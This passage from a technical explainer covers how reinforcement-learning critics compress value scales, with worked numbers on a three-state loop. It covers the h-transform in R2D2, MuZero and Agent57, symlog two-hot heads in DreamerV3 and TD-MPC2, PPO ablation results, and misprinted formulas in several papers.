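In a continuing task, raw values grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ). Under h they grow roughly in proportion to 1/√(1−γ), as long as they stay in the square-root range. For a perfect critic of the three-state loop, with ε = 0.001, the head outputs are:

| γ | Raw value of A | h(A) | h(B) | h(C) | Raw gap, A − B | Head gap, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.148 | 1.680 | 1.225 | 1.438 | 2.213 | 0.454 |
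| 0.9 | 11.070 | 2.485 | 2.166 | 2.321 | 2.103 | 0.319 |
| 0.99 | 101.007 | 9.201 | 9.099 | 9.150 | 2.010 | 0.102 |
| 0.999 | 1,001.001 | 31.655 | 31.622 | 31.639 | 2.001 | 0.034 |

As γ rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the raw value of A grows more than sixteenfold, but its head output grows only five and a half times. The gap in head output between the best and worst states shrinks from 0.45 to 0.10, although the raw gap hardly changes. This happens because h multiplies a small difference in raw value by its slope h′, which is 0.205 around a value of 5 and 0.051 around a value of 100. PopArt subtracts the offset before it scales, so its gap stays at about 2.45 for all these discount factors. The h-transform leaves the offset in place, so a larger offset makes h compress the differences between states more strongly.

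This reduces precision. An error of 0.1 in the head output becomes an error of about half a point in the raw value at γ = 0.8 and of 2 points, the whole distance between A and B, at γ = 0.99.

Head gaps also change when the rewards change in ways that don't affect the choice between states. If each step of the loop gave one more point, the head gap at γ = 0.99 would drop from 0.102 to 0.073, while the raw gap would stay the same. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 would multiply the head gap by about 50. So h only partly hides the scale of the rewards, and a given difference between two head outputs doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points.

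In return, an interpreter can convert the head's output to a raw value with only ε and the formula for h⁻¹, both of which stay valid for every checkpoint. Using the correct ε matters because a head output of 100 corresponds to a raw value of 8,547 with ε = 0.001 but 3,875 with ε = 0.01.

### The transformed Bellman backup

A critic that emits compressed values cannot use the ordinary Bellman equation, because rewards are still in points. Pohlen and colleagues therefore undo the compression before they add the reward, and compress the result again. For state A of the loop, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the steps are:

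1. Take the head output for the next state, B, which is 9.099, and invert it to get 98.997.
2. Multiply by γ to get 98.007.
3. Add the reward of 3 to get 101.007.
4. Apply h to get 9.201, the new target for A.

Without the inversion, the target would be 3 + 0.99 × 9.099 = 12.008, a sum of points and compressed points that corresponds to no return.

For an agent that chooses among actions, the full operator is

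(T_h Q)(s, a) = E[h(R + γ max h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The ordinary operator T is the same expression without h and h⁻¹. Its fixed point, the function that it leaves unchanged, is the optimal action value Q\*. One would like the fixed point of T_h to be h(Q\*), so that inverting the head output gives back the true value. Pohlen and colleagues prove this in two cases.

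Suppose first that h is linear, h(x) = αx with α > 0. Then T_h Q = E[αR + γ max Q], because the α outside cancels the 1/α from the inverse. This is the ordinary operator for a task with all rewards multiplied by α, and its fixed point is αQ\*.

Now let h be any strictly increasing, continuous function, but let the environment be deterministic, so that an action in a given state always leads to the same reward and next state. There is then nothing to average, and the expectation drops out. Applying T_h to h(Q\*) gives

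h(R + γ max h⁻¹(h(Q\*))) = h(R + γ max Q\*) = h(Q\*).

The same cancellation occurs when T_h is applied repeatedly. Each application ends with h and the next begins with h⁻¹, so k transformed backups are equivalent to applying h⁻¹ once, then the ordinary T k times, then h once. The ordinary backups converge to Q\*, so the transformed ones converge to h(Q\*).

This equivalence also means that compression does not help the critic learn the offset faster when each backup fully replaces the old estimate. In the loop at γ = 0.99, the raw value of A still takes 99 sweeps to reach 63 per cent of its final level. By then the head output has reached 77 per cent of its own final level, so a learning curve in head units makes the critic look closer to convergence than it is.

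In a random environment the expectation stays outside h, the cancellation fails, and the fixed point may differ from h(Q\*).

### What the contraction proof covers

For random environments, Pohlen and colleagues prove only that T_h is a contraction under a condition on γ. This means that each application of T_h brings any two value functions closer together by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated backups converge to it from any starting point.

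The proof follows an error through one backup. Take two critics whose head outputs differ by at most d. Inverting can stretch the difference to d/ε, since 1/ε is the steepest slope of h⁻¹. Taking the maximum over actions cannot enlarge it, and neither can adding the same reward to both. Discounting multiplies it by γ. Compressing multiplies it by at most ½ + ε, the steepest slope of h, and averaging over random outcomes cannot enlarge it either. After the backup the difference is therefore at most γ(½ + ε)/ε times d, and this factor is below 1 only if

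γ < ε/(½ + ε).

The theorem's limit on the discount factor is 0.0196 for ε = 0.01 and 0.002 for ε = 0.001. Practical agents use discount factors far above this, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them. R2D2 and MuZero used γ = 0.997. Pohlen and colleagues used 0.999, acknowledged that this is above the limit, and left the matter to future work.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. It combines the steepest part of h⁻¹, at huge values, with the steepest part of h, at zero. A single backup meets both only if the next state has a huge value and the reward almost cancels it. On a step without reward, the target is γ times the next value, the two slopes nearly cancel, and an error in the head output shrinks by a factor of about √γ. For the step from C to A at γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.995. If the next state had a value of 100 and the reward were −99, the target would be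 near zero and a small head error would grow almost tenfold. In a deterministic environment, even this growth does no lasting harm, because the errors of successive backups still combine as they do for the ordinary operator. This argument does not apply when outcomes are random, and only the experiments suggest that training is stable in that case.

### The evidence from Atari

Pohlen and colleagues combined h with human demonstrations and a temporal consistency loss, which penalizes changes that a training step makes to the critic's estimate of the next state. With a larger network, the agent beat an average human player in 40 of 42 games. They then removed the components one at a time in six games. When they replaced the transformed Bellman operator with the ordinary one, training remained stable but scores were much lower. Without the consistency loss, the agent learned faster at first,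 but its performance later collapsed, and the process often crashed with numerical errors.

So the consistency loss, not h, made γ = 0.999 workable in this agent. Pohlen and colleagues attributed the instability to the nearly equal targets of neighbouring states, and h brings those targets even closer together where the offset is large. In the loop at γ = 0.99, the raw values of B and C differ by 1.00, but their head outputs differ by only 0.05.

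They also tried PopArt in place of h. The agent learned in some games but did much worse overall. This is weak evidence against PopArt in general, since the runs lasted only 40 hours and the set-up was unfavourable to it. A quarter of each training batch came from expert play, so the critic was trained on very large targets from the start, before PopArt's moving averages had adjusted, whereas h is fixed and needs no adjustment.

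### R2D2

R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN) is a Q-learning agent whose recurrent network carries memory from one time step to the next. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues) reports that R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on the 57 Atari games. The agent used h with ε = 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps.

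R2D2's critic outputs a compressed action value directly, as one number per action. At γ = 0.997, a perfect critic would output 17.65 for A and 17.59 for B, where the raw values are 334.3 and 332.3. Because h preserves order, the action with the highest output also has the highest decoded value, so the agent can choose actions without inverting h. Only the training targets need h⁻¹. Code that runs a trained R2D2 agent may therefore not include the transform at all, and the numbers it prints are easy to mistake for points.

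Even with compression, a long horizon can make training unstable. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a variant of R2D2 with γ = 0.9999. The variant reached about human level in Skiing, where the penalty for a missed gate comes only at the end of the run. But across the full set of games, the same setting made the agent very unstable and lowered its scores, even though it still used h.

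### MuZero's value head

MuZero chooses its actions with a tree search, guided by a network that learns to predict rewards, values and promising actions for imagined futures. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) took the discount factor of 0.997 and the h-transform from R2D2 for their Atari experiments, but changed the form of the head's output. The last layer outputs probabilities for 601 bins, one for each whole number from −300 to 300 on the compressed scale.

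To make a target, the agent adds up ten observed rewards and a value from its search, all discounted and in points, and applies h. It then divides a weight of 1 between the bins for the two nearest whole numbers (two-hot encoding). At γ = 0.99, state A of the loop has a compressed value of 9.201, so bin 9 gets a weight of 0.799 and bin 10 gets 0.201. Training moves the predicted probabilities towards these weights with a cross-entropy loss, which Schrittwieser and colleagues found more stable than a squared error when rewards and values vary in scale. A second head predicts the immediate reward in the same way.

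The readout averages the bin numbers, weighted by their probabilities, and then applies h⁻¹. For A, the average is 9.201 and the resulting value is 101.007. Inverting the bins before averaging would give 101.16, an error of 0.15, compared with a difference of 2.01 between A and B.

The outermost bins correspond to raw values of about ±58,700. In raw units, the bins get wider away from zero. The first one above zero covers 3 points, one near a raw value of 100 covers about 20, and the last one covers 326. At γ = 0.99, the values of all three states in the loop lie between bins 9 and 10, with weights of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15 on bin 10. Recording only the most probable bin would give bin 9 for all three states.

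At γ = 0.997, the range was wide enough for the Atari benchmark. To reach the top of it, an agent would need to earn about 176 points per step indefinitely. MuZero's highest Atari score was about 1.67 million points, in Atlantis. Spread evenly over the longest episode the test allowed, with one decision every four frames, that is 62 points per decision and a value of about 20,700, or 163 in head units.

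*Continuous Control for Searching and Planning with a Learned Model* (Yang, Wei and Duvaud, 2020) extended MuZero to simulated robots with the same h and ε, but with only 21 bins, from −10 to 10. The largest raw value these bins can represent is 117, so the loop's values at γ = 0.997, about 333, would be out of range.

None of this applies to MuZero's board-game versions. Their only reward is the final result (−1, 0 or 1), future rewards are not discounted, and the critic learns with a squared error on the untransformed value. MuZero critics therefore produce two quite different kinds of output, depending on the version.

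### Normalization inside the search

MuZero applies a second rescaling that has nothing to do with h. The readout has already turned the head outputs back into points before the search begins. To decide which action to explore next, the search adds an action's estimated value to a bonus for promising actions that it has seldom tried. The bonus has a fixed scale, so the sum makes sense only if values have one too. In two-player board games values lie in a known range, but in Atari they can be almost any size. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore rescale each action value Q by the smallest and largest values found anywhere in the current search tree:

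Q̄ = (Q − min)/(max − min).

If a tree contained three actions with the values of A, B and C, the rescaled values would be 1, 0 and 0.50 at γ = 0.99, and 1, 0 and 0.44 at γ = 0.8. The rescaling removes both the offset and the unit of reward, and requires no prior knowledge of the game.

But the result depends on what else is in the tree. If the search adds one branch that ends the game and has a value of 0, then at γ = 0.99 the normalized values of A and B become 1 and 0.98, and the exploration bonus easily outweighs the difference between them. The same action can thus have a different Q̄ at each stage of one search. The unscaled Q is the value to save, because comparing logged values of Q̄ between moves or agents is meaningless.

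Min-max scaling also exposes errors that compression hides. At γ = 0.99, a head error of 0.01 around state A corresponds to 0.2 points of raw value, a tenth of the range from B to A, although it looks negligible next to an output of 9.2.

### Agent57 and its family of discounts

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. It learns 32 policies at once. Each has its own discount factor, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and its own weight β on an intrinsic reward, a bonus the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. Policies that explore more have shorter horizons. All 32 share the same networks, which take the policy's number as an input.

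A single Agent57 network therefore outputs values on very different scales. With an average reward of 1 per step, the offset is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999. The transform compresses these to 9.15 and 109, reducing the ratio between them from 100 to about 12. An interpreter who does not know which policy number the network received cannot tell whether a high output reflects a good situation or a long horizon.

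A separate component picks the policy for each episode based on the undiscounted game scores the policies have recently achieved, so the agent itself never has to compare values across discount factors.

Compression was not enough to let one network handle both the game's reward and the intrinsic reward. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested agents in a small room with a coin that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. As they raised the weight of the intrinsic reward, the older single-network agent increasingly failed to learn to collect the coin. Using a separate network for each reward made the agent much more robust. On a set of ten difficult Atari games, merging Agent57's two networks back into one reduced its performance by more than 20 per cent.

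Splitting the critic raises the question of how to add the two parts. Since both head outputs are compressed, the consistent way is to invert each, add them in reward units and compress the sum:

Q = h(h⁻¹(Q_game) + β h⁻¹(Q_intrinsic)).

The paper derives this formula, but the agent in its experiments used the plain sum, Q_game + βQ_intrinsic, while still training each part on compressed targets. The two rules can rank actions differently. For example, with β = 0.3, one action might have a raw game value of 100 and no intrinsic value, while another has a raw game value of 95 and an intrinsic value of 10. In reward units the totals are 100 and 98, so the first action is better. The plain sums of the head outputs are 9.15 and 9.59, which favor the second action because compression shrinks the large game values proportionally more than the small intrinsic value.

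Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared the two rules on the ten difficult games and found no difference in performance. They conjecture that the plain sum leads the agent to optimize some non-linear mixture of the two rewards. That may be harmless for playing Atari, but applying h⁻¹ to the total does not give a return, so anyone reading the values has to invert each part separately.

### Errors in the printed formulas

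Several published formulas contain errors that would corrupt a readout. MuZero's paper gives the transform as sign(x)(√(|x|+1) − 1 + εx), which wrongly puts the linear term inside the bracket that sign(x) multiplies. This makes no difference for positive x, but for negative x the two minus signs cancel, so the linear term raises the result instead of lowering it. With ε = 0.001, a raw value of −30,000 should become −202.2, but the printed formula gives −142.2. An interpreter who inverted the printed formula would decode a head output of −202.2 as about −80,000 instead of −30,000. The paper describes the transform as invertible, but the printed function has no inverse because its output rises again as x falls below −250,000.

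Pohlen and colleagues, whom MuZero's paper cites for the transform, put the linear term, εx, outside the bracket. Yang and colleagues do the same in their account of MuZero's method. The open-source reinforcement learning library DI-engine also does so in its code (*Source code for ding.rl_utils.value_rescale*), which multiplies the sign by the root part and then adds εx.

The appendix of *Agent57* gives h correctly but omits the square from the inverse. Without the square, the formula returns √(|x|+1) − 1, which is still compressed, so state A at γ = 0.99 would decode to 9.10 instead of 101.007. Pohlen and colleagues and DI-engine both include the square. Applying h and then the inverse to a few numbers, including large negative ones, reveals either mistake, because some of the numbers do not come back unchanged. This test does not catch a wrong ε. DI-engine's default is 0.01, while R2D2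 and MuZero use 0.001.

Two further details in *Agent57* could mislead. As written, its rule for the discount factors of the more exploratory policies gives 0.99997 for the last one. That value should evidently be 0.99, since the text describes a range that stops at 0.9999 and low discount factors for exploration. The paper also defines the transformed operator with the expectation inside h, whereas Pohlen and colleagues put it outside. With the expectation inside, the fixed point would be exactly h of the true value in any environment. But the agent applies h to each sampled target separately, so it learns the average of the transformed targets, which corresponds to the expectation outside h.

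### Where h survives

Among the systems of 2025 and 2026, Disco103 still uses the transform. This learning rule, discovered by an automated search, trains agents whose critics have the same interface as MuZero's. According to Luo, the value head has 601 bins from −300 to 300, ε is 0.001, and the readout averages over the bins before inverting the transform.

Luo also replaced this interface to see whether the agent depended on it. On Catch with rewards of normal size, the agent scored 0.997 with h, 0.999 with a linear scale and 1.000 with a narrower range of bins, where 1 is perfect play. The returns in Catch are small and need little compression, so the result does not show that h is unnecessary in games with large scores. The network's predictions differed more than the scores did. Averaged over many states, they occupied the equivalent of 2.2 bins with h and 1.5 with the linear scale.

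## Symlog and two-hot critics in DreamerV3

MuZero's bins suit Atari scores, but other kinds of tasks may need a new range, like the one Yang and colleagues chose for simulated robots. DreamerV3 avoids this choice by compressing returns with a logarithm, so one short scale covers values from a fraction of a point to hundreds of millions. The agent trains an actor (its policy network) and a critic on trajectories predicted by its world model, a learned model of the environment. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran it on more than 150 tasks, from walking robots to Minecraft, with a single set of hyperparameters. The discount factor is 0.997 in every task, as in R2D2 and MuZero.

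### Symlog and symexp

The transform, symlog, and its inverse, symexp, are

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

symexp(y) = sign(y)(e^|y| − 1).

The added 1 makes the logarithm work at zero, and the sign makes it work for losses. Symlog barely changes small numbers (0.1 becomes 0.095), but its slope, 1/(|x|+1), falls off quickly. At a raw value of 100 the slope is 0.0099, about a fifth of the slope of h. A perfect critic of the three-state loop would have these values in symlog units:

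| γ | symlog V(A) | symlog V(B) | symlog V(C) | Gap, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.967 | 1.596 | 1.778 | 0.371 |
| 0.9 | 2.491 | 2.299 | 2.395 | 0.191 |
| 0.99 | 4.625 | 4.605 | 4.615 | 0.020 |
| 0.997 | 5.815 | 5.809 | 5.812 | 0.006 |
| 0.999 | 6.910 | 6.908 | 6.909 | 0.002 |

A tenfold longer horizon multiplies the offset by ten, which adds about ln 10, or 2.30, to the logarithm of a large value. State A's symlog value rises by 2.13 between γ = 0.9 and 0.99 and by 2.28 between 0.99 and 0.999. The increases approach 2.30 because the 1 inside the logarithm becomes negligible as the values grow.

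The gap between states shrinks because a small difference in the logarithm is a relative difference. When the offset is large and positive,

symlog V(A) − symlog V(B) ≈ (V(A) − V(B)) / (r̄/(1−γ)) = (1−γ)(V(A) − V(B))/r̄.

The raw gap between A and B stays near 2, so the symlog gap falls in proportion to 1−γ, while the gap under h falls only with the square root of 1−γ. An error of 0.01 in symlog units corresponds to a raw error of about 1 per cent of one plus the raw value. For A, that is 0.07 points at γ = 0.8 but 1.03 points at γ = 0.99, about half the distance between A and B.

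Multiplying every reward in the loop by 1,000 adds about 6.9 to each compressed value at γ = 0.99 and leaves the gap at 0.020, whereas the gap under h grows about fiftyfold. Scaling the rewards therefore has the same effect on a large symlog value as scaling the horizon by the same factor. If one critic's values are 2.3 higher than another's, the rewards may be ten times as large or the horizon ten times as long, and it is impossible to tell which from the values alone.

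The offset causes most of the shrinkage in the gap. Adding one more point of reward per step would halve the gap to 0.010. Subtracting the average reward, as reward centering does, would widen it to 1.39, because the values would then lie on either side of zero, where symlog is steepest.

A logarithm also makes a learning curve look flatter than it is. After 99 sweeps at γ = 0.99, the raw value of A has reached 63 per cent of its final level, while its symlog value has reached 90 per cent and its value under h 77 per cent.

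### Two-hot encoding and the cross-entropy loss

The simplest way to use symlog is to have the head output one number, train it with a squared error against the symlog of the target, and apply symexp to recover the prediction. DreamerV3 does this for the sensor readings that its model reconstructs. For noisy targets such as rewards and returns, it uses a categorical head, which outputs one number (a logit) per bin. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

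The two-hot encoding that MuZero applies to whole-number bins also works when the bins are unevenly spaced. If the target x lies between neighbouring bins b_k and b_{k+1}, then

weight on b_{k+1} = (x − b_k)/(b_{k+1} − b_k),

weight on b_k = (b_{k+1} − x)/(b_{k+1} − b_k),

and all other bins get zero. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.two_hot_encode*, a page of software documentation, specifies that a target outside the range goes entirely to the nearest end bin. With bins at −1, 0 and 1, a target of 5 would therefore come back as 1.

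Training minimizes the cross-entropy, −Σ y_i ln p_i, where y_i are the target weights and p_i the predicted probabilities. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of bin i is

p_i − y_i.

The formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the critic's logits doesn't include the bins' positions. Each derivative lies between −1 and 1, and their absolute values sum to at most 2, whether the target is 6 points or 6 million. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 moves the target about 44 bins up DreamerV3's scale but doesn't enlarge the gradient. With a squared error on raw values, the gradient at the last layer would initially be 1,000 times larger.

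### How DreamerV3's critic stores a value

Hafner and colleagues place the bins by applying symexp to evenly spaced numbers from −20 to 20. The first version of the DreamerV3 paper used 255 bins, which is also the default in PyTorch's *SymExpTwoHot*, an implementation of the later design. With 255 bins, the evenly spaced numbers are 40/254, or 0.157, apart. Each bin's distance from zero, plus one, is therefore about 17 per cent larger than that of the next bin inward. The bins next to zero are at ±0.17. Near 100, two neighbouring bins are at 95.2 and 111.7, about 16 apart. The outermost bins are at ±485 million, 71 million from their neighbours.

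The critic's targets are in points. Starting from the end of an imagined sequence, with a prediction horizon of 16, the agent computes

R_t = r_t + γc_t[(1−λ)v(s_{t+1}) + λR_{t+1}],

where v is the critic's readout, c_t is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, and λ sets how far the target relies on later rewards instead of the critic's estimate. (The 2025 paper prints the value of the current state in place of v(s_{t+1}). The 2023 version has the next state, as the Bellman equation requires.) The agent then two-hot encodes R_t directly on the bins in points.

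At γ = 0.99, the values of all three states in the loop fall between the same two bins, at 95.2 and 111.7. The weight on the upper bin is 0.351 for A, 0.228 for B and 0.289 for C. At DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the values all fall between the bins at 288.8 and 338.3, and the weights for A and B differ by only 0.04. At γ = 0.8, each state's value falls between a different pair of bins.

This affects how strongly training separates the states. If the critic gave all three states the same output, the average of their target weights, its loss would exceed the minimum by 0.81 at γ = 0.8, by 0.006 at γ = 0.99, and by about 0.0015 at γ = 0.997. The size of the gradient no longer depends on the size of the target, but the part of the gradient that separates the states still shrinks as the horizon grows.

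The readout multiplies each probability by its bin's position in points and adds up the products:

V(s) = Σ p_i b_i.

For A at γ = 0.99, this is 0.649 × 95.2 + 0.351 × 111.7, or 101.0 with unrounded numbers. The result is already a raw value, so applying symexp to it would be a mistake.

Because the bins cover such a wide range, a tiny probability can change the sum a lot. A probability of one in a million on the top bin adds 485 points, raising the value of A from 101 to 586. A probability of four in a billion there adds 2 points, the gap between A and B. Such errors barely change the loss, since misplacing a probability of one in a million raises it by only about a millionth.

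Hafner and colleagues set the weights of the critic's last layer to zero at the start of training, because random weights could produce huge predictions that delayed learning. Zero weights give every bin a probability of 1/255, and the readout is zero because the positive and negative bins cancel. The positive bins contribute about 13 million and the negative bins about −13 million. Raising the top bin's logit by 0.01 would change the readout from 0 to about 19,000.

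The zero initialization also helps later in training. Two bins that have never received target weight start with equal logits and get equal gradients at every step, so their probabilities stay equal. Stray probability on the far positive bins is therefore matched on the far negative bins, as long as no target has come near either. This no longer holds for bins that have received an extreme target, for instance after one very large return early in training.

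Rounding can also spoil the cancellation, because a running total near 13 million in 32-bit floating point is accurate only to the nearest whole number. Hafner and colleagues therefore recommend summing the positive and negative bins separately, from small to large, before combining the two sums. This also matters when reimplementing the readout, especially for checkpoints from early in training.

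### Averaging before or after symexp

The first version of the critic worked differently. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, spaced the 255 bins evenly from −20 to 20 in symlog units. They applied symlog to each target, two-hot encoded the result, and read out the value as

V(s) = symexp(Σ p_i b_i),

with the b_i now in symlog units. So the 2023 design averages first and applies symexp afterwards, as MuZero does with h, while the 2025 design puts symexp into the bin positions and averages in points.

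For state A at γ = 0.99, the 2023 encoding puts a weight of 0.369 on the upper bin, and the 2025 encoding puts 0.351. Decoding one version's probabilities with the other version's rule gives an error of 0.3 points here, about 15 per cent of the gap between A and B. The error can be far larger when the probabilities spread over many bins. The 2023 readout is much less sensitive to stray probability: one in a million on the top bin moves it by 0.0016 points, compared with 485 points for the 2025 readout.

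Later agents and software libraries use both designs, so the name DreamerV3 is not enough to determine how to read a critic's output. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, a guide to the version in TorchRL (PyTorch's reinforcement learning library), warns that the original code keeps changing and that its presets can differ from the paper. TorchRL's two-hot class follows the 2025 design, but the library's default critic loss is the squared error between the symlog of the prediction and the symlog of the target. With that loss, the prediction is already in points and needs no inverse. Applying symexp to a prediction of 101 would produce a 44-digit number.

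The range also needs checking. DI-engine builds a symlog two-hot head with 255 outputs but passes it bounds of −1 and 1. If these are in symlog units, as the class name suggests, the head can't represent any value above 1.72, and the value of every state in the loop would be outside its range at every discount factor in the table.

### TD-MPC2 and its discount rule

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) uses bins in log space for an agent that controls simulated robots. The agent tries short action sequences in a learned model, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses a critic to estimate the rewards that follow each sequence. Because rewards differ widely between tasks, both the reward head and the critic are categorical and trained with cross-entropy losses. In the released code, the critic has 101 bins evenly spaced from −10 to 10 in symlog units. The readout averages over the bins and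 then applies symexp, so the largest value it can represent is about 22,000. TD-MPC2 trains five such critics and builds each target from the lower of two chosen at random, so a single head's readout is not quite the number the agent bootstraps from.

Unlike DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 sets the discount factor for each task from the length T of its episodes, counted in decisions:

γ = 1 − 5/T, limited to between 0.95 and 0.995.

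The effective horizon is thus a fifth of the episode, but never less than 20 steps or more than 200. A task with 100 decisions per episode gets γ = 0.95, and one with 500 gets 0.99. If the average reward were 1 and the task never ended, these discounts would give offsets of 20 and 100 points, or 3.04 and 4.62 in symlog units. Hansen and colleagues also trained a single network on 80 tasks, with a learned code for the task as one of its inputs. To compare its values between tasks, an interpreter needs each task's episode length as well as the inverse transform.

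A critic's value can be read out correctly and still be a bad estimate of the return. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the values that TD-MPC2's critic predicted at the start of an episode with the average discounted return over 100 episodes under the same policy. The critic overestimated the return by 15 per cent when a one-legged robot had to stand, by 231 per cent when a robot dog had to trot, and by 2,159 per cent when a humanoid with hands had to run.

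These errors look much smaller on the critic's own scale. For large returns, an overestimate of 15 per cent is a shift of 0.14 in symlog units, and one of 2,159 per cent is a shift of 3.1, or about 16 of the 101 bins. Lin and colleagues attribute the errors to a mismatch between policies, not to the logarithm. The planner collects the data, but the critic evaluates a separate learned policy. The data may rarely contain that policy's actions, so the critic's errors go uncorrected.

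### The actor's return normalization

DreamerV3 also rescales returns when it trains the actor. The actor's loss includes a bonus for randomness (entropy) with a fixed weight of 0.0003. If returns were a thousand times larger in one task than in another, the same bonus would have far less influence there. The agent therefore measures the range of returns in each training batch, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and keeps a running average of it, S. It weights each action by

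(R_t − v(s_t))/max(1, S).

The percentiles keep a few lucky episodes from inflating the range. The floor of 1 leaves small returns unchanged. In tasks where reward is rare, dividing by a standard deviation, as many agents do, would magnify tiny returns that may be little more than critic error.

In the loop, with equal visits to the three states and a perfect critic, S is 2.21 at γ = 0.8 and 2.01 at γ = 0.99. S depends on the spread of the returns, not on their offset. If all rewards were a tenth as large, S would be about 0.2, and the agent would divide by 1 instead of by S.

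None of this affects the critic, whose targets and readout remain in points. Someone interpreting the agent needs S only to convert logged advantages to points, by multiplying them by max(1, S). PopArt differs in practice because its μ and σ are part of the critic's readout.

### Evidence from DreamerV3

In 2023, Hafner and colleagues tested parts of the critic by replacing them. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation and clipping them at 10 did worse than symlog. A single output trained with a squared error on symlog values did worse than two-hot bins, and they report that bins speed up learning most when rewards are sparse. Two-hot bins did only slightly worse with the h-transform than with symlog.

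The evidence is therefore stronger for the bins than for the logarithm. It also leaves PopArt untested. Hafner and colleagues object that running statistics make the targets shift during training, but the method they compared was the PPO kind, which has no rewrite of the last layer to absorb such shifts. (They call h asymmetric, which is true only of the misprinted formula in MuZero's paper.)

The 2025 version repeated the tests on 14 tasks. Parts of the world model's loss mattered most, followed by the actor's return normalization and the two-hot heads. Each technique was critical in some tasks and made no difference in others.

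A more direct test of scale comes from BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks, some of which also exist in versions with rescaled rewards. The 2023 paper lists scores for DreamerV3 and for Muesli, an earlier agent, where higher is better:

| Task | DreamerV3, normal rewards | DreamerV3, rescaled | Muesli, normal rewards | Muesli, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.859 | 0.680 | 0.908 | 0.674 |
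| Cartpole | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.906 | 0.701 |
| Catch | 0.970 | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| MNIST | 0.762 | 0.477 | 0.790 | 0.615 |
| Mountain car | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.797 | 0.400 |

Scale does not affect DreamerV3's scores in Catch and Mountain car, but it does in the other three tasks. DreamerV3's average over all five tasks falls from 0.88 to 0.77, about half as much as Muesli's, which falls from 0.87 to 0.66. Most of the difference between the two agents comes from Mountain car, and individual scores are noisy because each configuration was run only once.

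Very small rewards may explain part of DreamerV3's drop. Symlog leaves them almost unchanged, and the bins nearest zero are 0.17 away from it, so a return of 0.001 changes the target weights by less than 1 per cent. The floor of 1 then prevents the actor from scaling such returns up, so the scheme is nearly insensitive to scale only when returns are large.

### Evidence from PPO

*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* tested whether the same techniques help an agent without a world model. The researchers added them to a well-tested PPO implementation, one at a time and all together, and trained it on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated robot tasks, with three to five runs each. They also removed techniques one by one from the full set.

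Symlog helped greatly on Atari when rewards were unclipped, and it was the only technique whose removal hurt performance there. Adding symlog alone made PPO slightly worse on Atari with clipped rewards and on the robot tasks, where returns already lie between 0 and 1,000. Without clipping, PPO with all the techniques recovered most of the performance of plain PPO with clipping but didn't surpass it.

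Two-hot encoding hurt PPO almost everywhere, even combined with symlog, which contradicts the DreamerV3 ablations. The bin ranges may be part of the reason. Without symlog, the researchers spread 255 bins over −15,000 to 15,000 for unclipped Atari games, about 118 points apart, and over −1,000 to 1,000 elsewhere, about 8 apart. With symlog, they used the 2023 readout, so they didn't test the 2025 design. The two agents also learn their internal representations differently. DreamerV3 learns them mainly by reconstructing observations, as Hafner and colleagues showed by blocking the gradients from one source at a time, while PPO learns them only from its policy and value losses.

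A side experiment on the game Breakout suggests that an agent's score can be a poor measure of its critic. More bins helped up to a point, and very wide ranges hurt. But when the researchers set the range to 1, so that the critic couldn't represent any larger value, the score dropped only a little. They suspect that the score would drop more in games with larger returns.

Designers also hope that normalization will spare them from tuning hyperparameters for each task. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with more than 4.3 million training runs of PPO variants on simulated robots. They rescaled the scores in each environment so that the 5th percentile of all results was 0 and the 95th was 1, and defined sensitivity as

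(average score with the best settings for each environment) − (average score with the best single setting for all).

If tuning for each environment gives 0.9 and the best shared setting gives 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.2. The variants included symlog value targets and percentile scaling, with and without the floor. Those that raised the tuned score also raised the sensitivity, and the rest had little effect on either. Normalization therefore didn't make PPO both better and easier to tune on these tasks. The robots' returns differ by orders of magnitude between environments, so a lack of variety in scale can't explain the result.

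### What later agents kept

Dreamer 4, DreamerV3's 2025 successor, kept the two-hot value head with exponentially spaced bins but dropped the actor's return normalization. Its policy update uses only the sign of each advantage, so the size of the returns no longer affects the update. The agent in *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) also predicts continuous values by classification. Lin and colleagues changed how TD-MPC2 trains its policy but kept the cross-entropy losses for rewards and values.

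## Distributional heads and the limits of their support

MuZero and DreamerV3 put their bins on a compressed scale, so a few hundred bins cover any return the agents are likely to get. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) introduced an older design, C51, in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. It spaces its bins evenly in plain reward units over a fixed range and clips returns outside that range. Many recent critics still use it.

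C51 is a distributional critic, which means it predicts the probability of each possible return instead of only the average. It is named for its 51 fixed return values, called atoms. For each action, the network outputs one probability per atom, and the readout is the average of the atoms weighted by these probabilities. The agent picks the action with the highest average, so the rest of the distribution affects only what the critic learns.

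### How C51 updates its atoms

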